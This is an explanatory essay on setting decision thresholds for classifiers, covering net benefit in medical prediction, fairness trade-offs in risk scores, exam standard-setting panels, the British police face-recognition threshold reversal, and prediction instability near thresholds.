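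A decision curve can justify using a model, but it can't show which threshold to use. It also assumes that anyone using a threshold of 31% weighs the two errors in the ratio that threshold implies. ADNEX can therefore look useful at 31% on a decision curve but, in the table of avoidable harm, look worse than operating on everyone. The table keeps the harms fixed while the threshold changes, as happens when a hospital adopts a threshold that doesn't match its view of the harms.

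Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 performance measures and recommend four things as essential: the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of usefulness such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of predicted risks for people with and without the condition. They advise against accuracy (the share of all cases classified correctly) and the Youden index. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), the journal version, explains that such measures can reward wrong probabilities unless the threshold is 50% or the base rate.

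The later group of women, for example, had 23% more cancers than ADNEX predicted. Correcting the model's probabilities moved more women above the 10% threshold, which led to about 13 more detected cancers and about 105 more false positives. Accuracy fell from 79% to 69%, while net benefit stayed at 0.44. Anyone judging by accuracy would have rejected the correction, even though it brought the predicted risks closer to the observed cancer rate and left the decisions just as useful.

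Accuracy nevertheless remains popular. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, on machine learning, algorithmic fairness and health. Accuracy was the most common measure for binary classifiers at the machine learning and fairness conferences. The researchers point out that using accuracy for prostate cancer screening amounts to treating erectile dysfunction as half as bad as death.

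### When the harms are unknown or disputed

Wynants and colleagues accept that reliable figures for the formula are rarely available and may not carry over from one country or decade to another. But any threshold implies a ratio of harms, even if nobody has stated it. A hospital that uses ADNEX at 31% is acting as if catching a cancer were worth only about two unnecessary operations. If 80 is the right value for the benefit of catching a cancer, that threshold would make sense only if about 36% of unnecessary operations caused severe harm, instead of the estimated 5%.

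Rough estimates can therefore rule out some thresholds even if they can't identify the best one. Suppose Wynants and colleagues put the harm of a false positive at half its true value and the benefit of catching a cancer at twice its true value. The correct threshold would then be 10 / (10 + 40), or 20%, still well below 31%.

The objection is harder to answer when the harms are of different kinds. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) applies the same reasoning to jailing defendants before trial. The threshold is the harm of detaining a person divided by the benefit of preventing a crime. If the benefit is twice the harm, a judge should detain anyone with at least a 50% chance of committing a crime. Doctors can at least count complications and deaths on both sides, but no similar count shows how many months of an innocent person's freedom equal one assault.

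Vickers and colleagues reply that any use of a model requires a threshold. If nobody can say whether a risk of 40% is high or low, the model can't guide the decision. I find this convincing against someone who wants to use the score without discussing values, but not against someone who thinks it is wrong to jail people for crimes they have not committed, however many crimes this would prevent. That person would reject any threshold because they object to the action itself.

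### Whose values count?

Experts with the same information act at very different levels of risk. *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations* inferred doctors' thresholds from their advice on simulated patients with raised eye pressure. The most common threshold was close to what expert opinion or formal analysis supported, but some doctors recommended treatment in most cases and others in almost none.

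Some of this variation may be reasonable, because patients differ in what they fear. Vickers and colleagues contrast a man with school-age children, who wants to find any lethal cancer early, with an older man who dislikes invasive procedures. The formula can give each patient a different threshold, provided the doctor tells the patient the risk and not just the label.

Institutions set the thresholds applied to defendants, welfare recipients and loan applicants, and they may count only their own losses. Suppose a bank earns 10 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses 90 on one that goes unpaid. It breaks even when the risk of default is 10 / (10 + 90), or 10%, so it should refuse anyone at or above that risk. If a wrongful refusal also costs the applicant 20, the threshold that takes both sides into account is 30 / (30 + 90), or 25%. Default may harm the borrower too, which would lower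 the threshold. Corbett-Davies and Goel also note that a bank's best threshold may not be society's.

I think the most serious practical weakness of the approach is that an institution can present a self-serving threshold as the result of a calculation, because the arithmetic is sound whichever costs go into it. Publishing the costs lets other people dispute them.

### When scores are not probabilities

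The formula gives the threshold as a probability, so it works only if the scores are calibrated probabilities. Poor calibration can make using a model worse than having none. In an example from Vickers and colleagues, a cancer model ranks patients well but predicts only a tenth of each patient's true risk, so a man with a 40% risk is told 4% and declines a biopsy.

A model may rank cases better than another but be less well calibrated. *Decision curve analysis* describes an example from prostate cancer, in which the Sunnybrook model had a higher AUC than the PCPT model (0.67 versus 0.61) but its predictions were somewhat miscalibrated. A decision curve accounts for both ranking and calibration, and shows which model would lead to better decisions at a given threshold.

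One remedy is to recalibrate the scores on local cases and then apply the formula. The other is to try every threshold on local cases with known outcomes and keep the one with the lowest total harm. Flores and colleagues note that this second method amounts to recalibrating the model. If a missed cancer is nine times as bad as a false positive, the formula gives a threshold of 10%. In the later ADNEX group, the least harmful threshold was 6% on the uncorrected scores and 15% on the corrected ones. The corrected figure probably differs from 10% because a sample of 894 women is too small to locate the minimum precisely. The second method is therefore open to the same chance effects as the Youden index, although it minimises the right quantity, total harm.

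The second method also works for scores that were never probabilities, such as the output of the Epic sepsis model. For a face match, the formula gives the likelihood ratio the police should require. If they would accept nine wrong stops for each right one, the threshold is a probability of 10%. In the earlier example, where the suspect is one of 10,000 people, reaching 10% requires a likelihood ratio of about 1,100. If the suspect were one of only 100 people, a ratio of 11 would be enough.

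Scores can be well calibrated overall and wrong for a particular group. In data from Broward County, Florida, Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5. A single threshold on that score would hold women to a stricter standard than men.

A score may also be calibrated to the wrong outcome. If police arrest Black people more often than white people for the same minor offence, a model that correctly predicts arrests will overstate how often Black people offend. No choice of threshold can correct this. Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest predicting outcomes less open to this bias, such as arrests for violent crime.

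### When capacity is limited

The formula assumes that helping one person never prevents another from getting help. Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, show that the usual calculation overstates the net benefit when resources are limited. If a hospital has only three intensive care beds, for example, flagging a fourth patient achieves nothing once the beds are full.

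They propose including the limit in the calculation before the hospital starts using the model. If staff can convert surgical beds into intensive care beds for patients at very high risk, the hospital recovers some of the lost benefit. A false positive does more harm in a converted bed because it also takes away a surgical bed, so these beds need a higher threshold. Waiting lists have a similar effect because, as Wynants and colleagues point out, each unnecessary referral delays somebody who needs the appointment.

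A threshold based on the harm from errors is still useful as a minimum, which a staffing quota alone can't supply. If that harm justifies action at 10% but an agency has time only for cases above 25%, it should use 25%. The cases in between warrant action but don't get it because the agency is short of staff.

### Equal thresholds and equal error rates

A single threshold can produce very different error rates in different groups, even with perfectly calibrated scores. Suppose everyone's risk of some outcome is either 10% or 40%, and the system flags anyone above 30%. Group A has 500 people at each level of risk. Group B has 200 at the higher level and 800 at the lower. Among people who go on to have the outcome, the system would be expected to miss 20% in Group A and 50% in Group B. Among those who don't, it would be expected to flag 40% in Group A and about 14% in Group B.

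| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged without the condition | 300 | 120 |
| All people without the condition | 750 | 840 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 14% |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 40% |

With one threshold for both groups, everyone with the same risk gets the same label, and a flag means the same thing in each. The false positive rates differ only because more people in Group A are at high risk. Making the rates equal would require raising the threshold for Group A or lowering it for Group B, and some people with the same risk would then get different labels. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) makes this point about COMPAS, arguing that demanding equal false positive rates means demanding a relatively lower threshold for the group with the lower base rate.

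The effect can be large in real data. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, trained their own risk model on records of 3,377 defendants in Broward County and calculated what would happen if judges detained the riskiest 30%. Among defendants who were not later arrested for a violent crime, judges using one threshold for everyone would detain 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

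The researchers then chose separate thresholds that made these rates equal while still detaining 30% of defendants overall. Violent crime by released defendants rose by an estimated 7%, and 14% of the people detained would have been released under a single threshold. Making the overall detention rates equal instead raised the estimate to 9%. These figures use arrests to measure violent crime, so any bias in arrests affects them.

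Equal selection rates across groups can also harm the people they are supposed to help. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) considers diabetes screening, assuming a test is worthwhile for patients with a risk of 1.5% or more. This threshold would screen 76% of white patients, 88% of Black patients, 90% of Hispanic patients and 93% of Asian patients. Screening 85% of each group would mean testing white patients whose risk is too low to justify it and leaving out patients in the other groups who would benefit.

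These are good arguments against judging a threshold by error rates alone, but they don't show that equal thresholds are always fair. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe how a malicious official could discriminate while applying the same threshold to everyone. Suppose 20% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants reoffend. The official uses criminal records to sort Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores white defendants' records and gives them all a risk of 20%. The scores are calibrated for both groups, yet with a shared threshold of 30%, the official detains only Black defendants.

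The harms may also differ between groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel allow that detaining Black defendants might do more social harm than detaining white ones, in which case a formula that sets thresholds by weighing harms would itself give different thresholds for the two groups. The purpose of the decision matters too. In a project that used a model to offer social services to people at risk of reoffending, *Case Study* (2020) tried slightly different thresholds for each racial group, so that the model would find a similar share of the people who needed help in each. Critics object that such adjustments treat people with similar risks differently, but a false positive here is an unnecessary offer of help, which is much easier to justify than unnecessary detention.

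I think a shared threshold is the better starting point when the action is a punishment, the harms are similar across groups, and the scores use the available information equally well for each group. A gap in error rates is then a reason to check these conditions, but it doesn't prove that the threshold is unfair.

### Asking a panel

Examiners have long faced a similar problem in deciding how many questions a candidate must answer correctly to qualify as a doctor or dentist. They usually ask a panel of experts to follow a structured procedure. In the Angoff method, each panellist imagines a candidate who is only just competent and estimates the probability that this candidate would answer each question correctly. The pass mark is the sum of these probabilities, averaged over the panel. In a simpler version, panellists judge only whether the candidate would answer each question correctly,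 yes or no.

In the borderline-group method, examiners who have watched real candidates perform identify those who could reasonably either pass or fail, and the pass mark is the typical score of this group, often the median. To set a classifier's threshold this way, an agency could have experienced staff review past cases without seeing the scores, pick out those that could reasonably be decided either way, and use the median score of those cases. This would work even if the scores were not probabilities.

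Panels can agree quite closely. *Consistency between inter-institutional panels using a three-level Angoff-standard setting in licensure tests* compared two panels from independent dental schools that rated the same Swedish licensing exams for dentists trained abroad. On average, the panels rated the questions similarly and ranked them in a similar order. The study did not examine whether members of the same panel agreed with one another.

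A small difference between thresholds can still affect many people. *Possibility of independent use of the yes/no Angoff and Hofstee methods* reports on two ways of setting a pass mark for the 2022 Korean medical licensing exam, using a panel of 14. The yes/no Angoff method gave a pass mark of 198 out of 320. The Hofstee method, in which panellists state the lowest and highest pass marks and failure rates they would accept, gave 204. The difference is less than 2% of the total marks, but using the higher pass mark would raise the failure rate from 4.9% to 6.7%, or 18 more failures per 1,000 candidates.

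The Korean panellists came closer to agreement over several rounds of discussion and voting. *Standard setting for dental knowledge tests* describes a similar result from 1990, when judges agreed most after feedback on their first ratings. But agreement after discussion is weak evidence that the answer is right, because panellists may have deferred to the most confident person rather than learned from one another. The Swedish result is more persuasive because the two panels came from separate schools.

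An exam panel also has an easier question to answer, because its members know from experience what a competent dentist can do. A classifier's threshold depends instead on how many false positives are acceptable for each true positive. A panel that only picks out borderline cases may reproduce its profession's habits, including bad ones.

It therefore seems better to ask a panel about the harms and use the formula to calculate the threshold. The clinicians who proposed 5% to 40% for ADNEX did something similar. Jacobs, Keter and colleagues (2023), in *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, adapted a formal consensus technique to find the lowest probability of disease at which doctors should act. The choice of panellists will affect the threshold. Wynants and colleagues note that doctors tend to value health outcomes differently from patients, so a panel of only doctors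 may settle on a threshold that their patients would reject.

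## What happened when British police changed their face-matching thresholds?

In September 2024, Britain's police chiefs learned that the software they used to search custody photographs produced more false matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. They ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. A month later they reversed the order because forces complained about losing leads. The case is unusually well documented because the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, has published the software's error rates at five thresholds, and journalists have seen police papers on what happened to real searches.

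### Searching stored photographs

Investigators often have a picture of a suspect they can't name, perhaps from a security camera, a doorbell or social media. They can compare it with the Police National Database's custody photographs, about 19 million pictures that police took of people they had detained. The software scores the stored photographs for similarity to the suspect's picture and returns the highest-scoring ones as candidates. Two settings control the list: the maximum number of candidates, and the threshold score a photograph must reach to appear. If the suspect isn't in the database, a search with no threshold still returns a full list of other people, while a search with a high enough threshold returns nothing.

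Forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's work. A trained operator compares the candidates with the picture by eye and passes any match to an investigating officer, who must look for other evidence before acting on it.

Live face recognition compares each passer-by with a watchlist of people the police want to find, often a few thousand, and alerts a nearby officer to a possible match. Under the rules in the government's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet*, the officer needs reasonable grounds as well as the alert to make an arrest. A false positive in live scanning affects a passer-by, whom the police may stop within seconds, whereas one in a search of stored photographs affects somebody whose old custody picture resembles the suspect and who may live at the other end of the country.

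### What the laboratory found

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of the database's software, made by Cognitec. The Home Office published the report in December 2025. The test used 401 volunteers, who were actors, extras and police cadets aged 12 to 76. Researchers had custody-style photographs of them, pictures from phones and digital cameras, and selfies. They added about 180,000 real custody photographs, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women.

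The researchers ran 3,513 searches in which the stored images included another photograph of the volunteer. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of them. They ran a second set of 3,914 searches in which the stored images did not include the volunteer, so any candidate it returned was a false positive. The next table shows the results at each threshold. Sensitivity is the share of searches in the first set that returned the right person. The other columns show the share of searches in the second set that returned at least one stranger.

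| Threshold | Sensitivity | False positives, all volunteers | White volunteers | Black volunteers | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, Black men had a false positive rate of 0.4%, so the high figure for Black volunteers came almost entirely from women. Asian volunteers had a rate of 4.0%. The rate was also higher for people in their twenties (5.2%) than for those over 41 (0.1%).

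Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women at certain settings. That was the ratio at a threshold of 0.80, where the rates were 9.9% and 0.1%. The ratio was about 12 at 0.75 and about five at 0.70. The gap in percentage points is a better guide to how many people each threshold affects, because the ratio makes the software look fairest at 0.70, where a search for a Black woman who wasn't in the database returned a stranger 72% of the time.

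The ratio is also very imprecise. If the searches were spread evenly among the volunteers, about 1,600 involved white people, so a rate of 0.04% probably reflects a single false match. One more would have roughly halved the ratio. It is much clearer that a gap exists, because Black women had nearly 60 false results from about 590 searches.

Most people wrongly listed as candidates share the sex and ethnicity of the person in the picture. The laboratory estimated who would be wrongly listed first at a threshold of 0.70 if the pictures reflected the mix of people police arrest. Black women would make up 9% of this group, although they are about 1% of the people arrested in the groups studied, while white men would make up 29%, compared with 69% of those arrested.

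A threshold of 0.90 eliminated false positives in the test, but the software still found 98% of the Asian volunteers who were present, compared with 91% of the white ones and 87% of the Black ones. Suspects are unlikely to object to a missed match, but victims might, and so might the families of missing people, since police also use the database to identify missing and dead people.

### Where would the test put the threshold?

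The laboratory's figures also show what police would gain and lose by raising the threshold one step at a time. Suppose that in 200 of every 1,000 searches, the database includes the person in the picture.

| Change in threshold | Correct results lost | False results avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 to 0.75 | 1 | 156 |
| 0.75 to 0.80 | 1 | 83 |
| 0.80 to 0.85 | 3 | 20 |
| 0.85 to 0.90 | 11 | 2 |

On these figures, a threshold below 0.80 would be hard to defend unless one lead is worth more than 80 searches that point to the wrong person. A threshold of 0.85 looks reasonable. The last step, to 0.90, removes more correct results than false ones.

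Real searches differ from the test in ways that support both higher and lower thresholds. The larger database is a reason to set a higher one. It is about 100 times as large as the test database, so a suspect has many more possible lookalikes. As long as false positives are rare, they increase roughly in proportion to the number of stored photographs. The 0.2% rate at 0.85 would then become about 20%, and raising the threshold to 0.90 would avoid up to 160 false results instead of two. This probably overstates the effect, because Black women had most of the false results at 0.85 and presumably make up far less of the real database than the one-sixth they made up in the test.

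Poor picture quality is a reason to set a lower threshold. The volunteers' photographs were sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, whereas a still from a security camera may be dark, blurred or taken from above. Poor pictures tend to give true matches lower scores, so a high threshold would exclude more true matches. The laboratory warns that police may have to adjust the threshold to the pictures they use. Its test shows that the bias exists and that a higher threshold reduces it, but not which threshold is best for the database.

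### A month at the higher threshold

Police chiefs learned of the bias from an earlier review by the same laboratory, and the National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold. Wilding and Boffey obtained council documents showing that the share of searches with a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. If forces were already running about 25,000 searches a month, roughly 10,500 fewer would have produced a possible match.

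According to the documents, the higher threshold greatly reduced the bias by race, age and sex, but it also had a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Forces complained that a previously effective tactic now gave results "of limited benefit". The council reversed the decision the month after making it.

Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, replied that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. He asked whether the technology was useful only if its users accepted racial and gender bias, and added that false matches waste police time and harm the people wrongly matched. The Home Office answered that people are involved at every step and that trained officers carefully review results before anyone acts on them.

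The public heard nothing about this for over a year. Even the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law and was in regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies, learned of the bias only in late November 2025. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called this "disappointing".

The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. However, the *Summary* puts the software's sensitivity at over 99% at the setting police use. In the laboratory's table, sensitivity is 99.0% at 0.80 and higher at lower thresholds, so the threshold was probably 0.80 or less. The Home Office also wrote that the software was more likely to include some groups wrongly "in a limited set of circumstances". That might describe a threshold of 0.80 fairly, but it would be a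 poor description of 0.75, where more than a third of the searches for absent Black women returned a stranger.

### Were the lost matches right or wrong?

The fall from 56% to 14% shows how many searches lost all their candidates. To judge the decision, one would also need to know how many of those candidates were the person in the picture. The next table gives two invented possibilities that both fit the published percentages.

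| Per 100 searches | Mostly false matches lost | Mostly correct matches lost |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates at the lower threshold | 56 | 56 |
| Right person among them | 16 | 44 |
| Candidates at the higher threshold | 14 | 14 |
| Right person among them | 14 | 13 |
| Correct leads lost | 2 | 31 |

In the first case, the police lost two correct leads and avoided 40 searches that returned only the wrong people, so reversing the decision was a mistake. In the second, they lost 31 correct leads and avoided 11 such searches, so they had good reason to complain.

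The laboratory's results are closer to the first case. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only 7% of the correct matches in the test, while the number of real searches that returned a candidate fell by three-quarters. But the second case is possible if most police pictures are poor. A force could find out by listing the candidates from that month's searches that appeared only at the lower threshold and checking how many investigators later confirmed by other means. Wilding and Boffey mention no such comparison. The forces' complaint was therefore about the number of leads, and it's unclear whether anyone knew how many of the lost leads were good.

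The share of searches that return a candidate is a poor measure of success because lowering the threshold never reduces it. At a threshold of zero, it would be 100%. The share also varies widely between forces. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports that only 2% of Police Scotland's searches produce a potential match, though that figure may include only the matches that staff have checked.

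CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face-comparison software, cites more recent figures from the police inspectorate. The inspectorate counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned a candidate. That is about 24,000 searches a month, so most were probably of the national database. If so, a larger share of searches now returns a candidate than before the 2024 change. The threshold may have fallen further, but better pictures or a different way of counting could also explain the increase.

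### Do officers check the matches?

The Home Office's defence depends on the officers who review the possible matches. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests resulting from searches of the national database. But nobody knows how many people police have questioned because of a false match, and a force would have trouble finding out if it didn't record why it suspected each person.

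After the laboratory's test, the Home Office asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine searches of stored photographs, which police call retrospective facial recognition (RFR). The inspectors reported in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's coverage, quotes their finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some investigators made too few other enquiries before acting on a match. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on the result that they took inappropriate action.

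The Home Office had said that officers always look for other evidence, but the inspectors found that they don't always do so. This doesn't show that the checks usually fail, since "some investigators" could mean a handful and the summary gives no error rate. The inspectors also found that the software was still more likely to flag people from ethnic minorities wrongly. Lowering the threshold had made the checks more important, because it gave officers more strangers to rule out. They are hard to rule out by eye, since the software has picked them from millions of photographs for their resemblance to the suspect.

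The inspectors also found users submitting blurred pictures and pictures with several faces. This gives some support to the forces' argument about lost matches, because a true match is more likely to fall below a high threshold if the picture is bad. But a force could also reject unusable pictures before searching, instead of lowering the threshold for every search.

Ben Russell, who leads on face recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, said police remained committed to using these searches ethically and proportionately. Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch said the findings meant innocent people ran a much higher risk of arrest for crimes in towns they had never visited. She added that police were failing to log searches, so people could become suspects without learning why. The inspectors wanted a clearer legal framework, which the government had promised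 a week earlier in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026).

### The replacement software

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from another supplier, Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports results from the same kinds of searches with the same volunteers. When the volunteer was among the stored images, the correct photograph always scored at least 3,981. When the volunteer was absent, no stranger scored above 3,051. Any threshold between those scores, such as 3,500, would have produced no errors for any group.

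This large improvement doesn't depend entirely on finding the perfect threshold. With the new software at a lower threshold, 2% of searches for people who weren't in the database returned a false match. The rate was 3.8% for Black women and 1.1% for white women. With the old software, the overall rate was 2.7%, and the rates were 9.9% for Black women and 0.1% for white women.

The gap between 3,051 and 3,981 will be narrower in practice, because the closest stranger among 19 million photographs will usually score higher than the closest among 180,000. If the trend in the laboratory's figures continues, police would need a threshold of very roughly 3,300 to keep false positives near 1%. That threshold would still have found every volunteer, but true matches could score much lower when the pictures are blurred. If many fall below the threshold, forces will have the same reason as in 2024 to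 ask for a lower one, which could bring back the differences between groups.

The Home Office planned to begin operational tests in early 2026. The inspectors' November remarks about bias suggest that the old software was still in use during at least part of their inspection.

### Different scales in live recognition

Police can't copy a threshold from one face-matching system to another, because each developer chooses its own scale. One product has a threshold of 3,500, for example, and another has a threshold of 0.80. Even when two scales both run from 0 to 1, the same score can represent very different degrees of resemblance. The National Physical Laboratory warns that thresholds for different algorithms are not directly comparable.

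The live systems show how easy it would be to mistakenly compare thresholds across different software. Early British deployments of NEC's software used a threshold of 0.55. In 2023 the laboratory published tests of that software at settings from 0.56 to 0.64 and found bias at the lower ones. The Metropolitan Police have used 0.64 since July 2024. That is strict for NEC's live system, but in a search of stored photographs with Cognitec's software it would be more lenient than any threshold in the laboratory's table. Essex Police used 55 with software from a third company, Corsight. That setting is unrelated to NEC's old 0.55, although it looks like the same number written as a percentage.

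Comparing systems requires their error rates on the same people with the same number of stored photographs, not just a record of alerts. According to *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, a government data release, a single camera at the port of Holyhead scanned 2,038 faces over three days with a threshold of 0.64 and a watchlist of 1,942, and produced no alerts. Nobody on the watchlist may have travelled that week, or somebody may have scored just below the threshold.

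### Seven false alerts

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports a test of Corsight's system on video from five police deployments in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022. In the video, 401 volunteers each walked past the cameras about ten times among the ordinary crowds. The researchers compared the volunteers' faces with 180,000 custody photographs, a far larger watchlist than police use, to get enough false alerts to study.

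At a threshold of 55, the system recognised the volunteers on 89% of their walks when their photographs were on the watchlist. When their photographs were absent, it gave a false alert on 0.17% of walks. For a watchlist of 18,000, this implies about one false alert per 5,700 people who pass. About 35,000 people passed the cameras on one day in Oxford Street, so police could expect about six false alerts on a day like that. With a watchlist of 1,800, they could expect one every day or two.

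At a threshold of 55, sensitivity ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on one day at Piccadilly Circus. This variation was slightly larger than the variation between demographic groups, although different volunteers took part on different days.

The laboratory considers the system equitable at a threshold of 55, because the differences between groups were not statistically significant. But there were only seven false alerts, from three people: a Black woman, a Black man and an Asian man. The averages for each group imply that the woman set off five of the seven, on about half of her walks, so the false alert rate would have been about 70% lower without her.

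| Threshold | False alerts | Volunteers affected | Rate, Black volunteers | Rate, white volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 48 | 27 | 3.52% | 0.12% |
| 50 | 21 | 10 | 1.71% | 0.00% |
| 55 | 7 | 3 | 0.54% | 0.00% |
| 60 | 2 | 1 | 0.18% | 0.00% |
| 63 | 0 | 0 | 0.00% | 0.00% |

At thresholds of 50 and below, the differences between groups were statistically significant. The pattern at 55 was similar, but with fewer people. The bias therefore seems more likely to continue at 55, where the sample is too small to detect it, than to stop somewhere between 50 and 55. Raising the threshold still helps because far fewer people in every group get a false alert.

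The laboratory's verdict also depends on the length of the watchlist. Police guidance suggests that fewer than one passer-by in 1,000 should set off a false alert. At a threshold of 50, the expected false alert rate for Black women is about one in 375 with a watchlist of 18,000, and one in 3,750 with a watchlist of 1,800. The laboratory therefore judges the same software at the same threshold to be inequitable with the longer list and equitable with the shorter one. A force that adds names to its watchlist without raising the threshold may lose the equitable performance that the test seemed to show.

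Essex Police paused their live deployments after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). Other forces may prefer a threshold at which the laboratory found no false positives, but that result is not conclusive because the volunteers included only 60 Black women. If one Black woman in 20 resembled someone on the watchlist closely enough to set off an alert, a group of 60 would still include no such women about 5% of the time.

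## How likely is a borderline case to get a different label next time?

The British police chiefs changed a threshold but not the photographs or the software. Elsewhere, scores change even though the threshold is fixed and nothing about the people has changed, so a case just above the threshold can end up just below it.

Most classifiers give the same score every time they process the same file, so a label changes only if something around the person does. Several things can change:

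- The input, such as a new scan or photograph of the same person. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) examined seven features of how staff take a mammogram, including compression force and X-ray exposure. AuntMinnie's *Mammography acquisition parameters affect both AI, radiologist reads* reports that they affected both AI and human readers.
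- Random choices in training. Engineers usually start a neural network from random numbers, and different numbers lead to slightly different models.
- The training sample. Another year's records would have produced another model. So would the same records if luck had gone differently: of 100 prisoners with a 40% risk of reoffending, about 40 will reoffend, but chance partly determines which 40. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) treats this chance in the recorded outcomes as a source of conflicting models in its own right.
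- The software, either the classifier itself or the equipment that supplies its data.
- For a language model, the wording of the prompt or of the text it assesses. Language models often choose words partly at random, so the same prompt can also produce two different labels.

The threshold may also move if a team re-estimates it on a new sample. Which of these changes matters depends on the situation. A patient who has a second scan next week will usually have the same model assess a slightly different image, while a prisoner may be assessed by a new model if the prison service retrains it between assessments. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) separates two of these effects by retraining models 100 times on fresh samples, then 100 times on one sample, changing only the random seed.

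### A worked example

Suppose an agency retrains its classifier many times, and one applicant's scores average 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.04. If the scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of them lie between 0.49 and 0.57. The threshold of 0.50 is 0.03 / 0.04 = 0.75 standard deviations below the average, so about 23% of the models score the applicant below it.

Two models disagree when one gives a positive label and the other a negative one. The probability of this is 2 × 0.23 × 0.77, or about 35%. The table shows how quickly it falls as the average score moves away from the threshold. The last column assumes that the average score is a calibrated probability.

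| Average score | Models giving a negative label | Chance that two models disagree | Chance that a positive label is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.51 | 40% | 48% | 49% |
| 0.53 | 23% | 35% | 47% |
| 0.55 | 11% | 19% | 45% |
| 0.58 | 2% | 4% | 42% |
| 0.60 | 0.6% | 1.2% | 40% |

At a score of 0.60, retraining the model hardly ever changes the label, but the label is still wrong for four people in ten. Getting the same label after retraining is therefore poor evidence that it is right.

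Whether a case is borderline depends on how much its score varies as well as how close it is to the threshold. If the standard deviation were 0.01, only about one model in 700 would put the applicant with an average of 0.53 below the threshold, compared with 38% of models if it were 0.10. Each independent source of noise increases the variation. If a new photograph shifts the applicant's score with a standard deviation of 0.03, the combined standard deviation is √(0.04² + 0.03²) = 0.05, and the chance of a negative label rises from 23% to 27%.

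The number of people affected depends on how many have scores near the threshold. If people's average scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each person's score varied between models with a standard deviation of 0.04, two models would label 4.5% of people differently. If half of the average scores lay between 0.45 and 0.55, they would label 19% differently.

### Equally accurate models, different labels

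Predictive multiplicity is the existence of several models of equal overall accuracy that label the same individual differently. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, measured it in eight datasets on US defendants and prisoners, the smallest covering 5,380 people and the largest 114,522. For each dataset they found the linear model with the fewest errors, then looked for rivals with an error rate at most one percentage point higher. They defined two measures:

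- Ambiguity is the share of people who would get a different label from at least one rival.
- Discrepancy is the largest share of labels that could change if an agency switched to a single rival.

Calculating ambiguity meant building, for each person, the most accurate model that gave that person the opposite label. The person counted as ambiguous if this model's accuracy was within one percentage point of the best model's. Ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53% across the eight datasets. In the COMPAS data on rearrest for any crime, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. In the COMPAS data on violent rearrest, ambiguity was 73% for African Americans and 37% for white people.

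These are worst cases. Ambiguity includes a person even if the only model that labels them differently is one that no engineer would happen to build, so an ambiguity of 44% does not mean that a label has a 44% chance of changing. When Marx and colleagues instead fitted 1,100 ordinary logistic regressions with different settings, they found an ambiguity of only 10% and a discrepancy of 7%. They warn against using such a simple search to show that a problem is absent, but its results may be closer to what an agency would see if it retrained its model.

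Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured something closer to the chance of a different label. Their self-consistency is the probability that two models, trained in the same way on different samples, give a person the same label. They estimated it by drawing 101 random resamples of the training records and training a model on each. If B₀ of the B models give a negative label and B₁ a positive one,

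self-consistency = 1 − 2 × B₀ × B₁ / (B × (B − 1))

The probability that two models chosen at random give the same label is 1 when every model agrees and about 0.5 when they split evenly. For the applicant in the worked example, 23 negative labels from 100 models would give a probability of 0.64.

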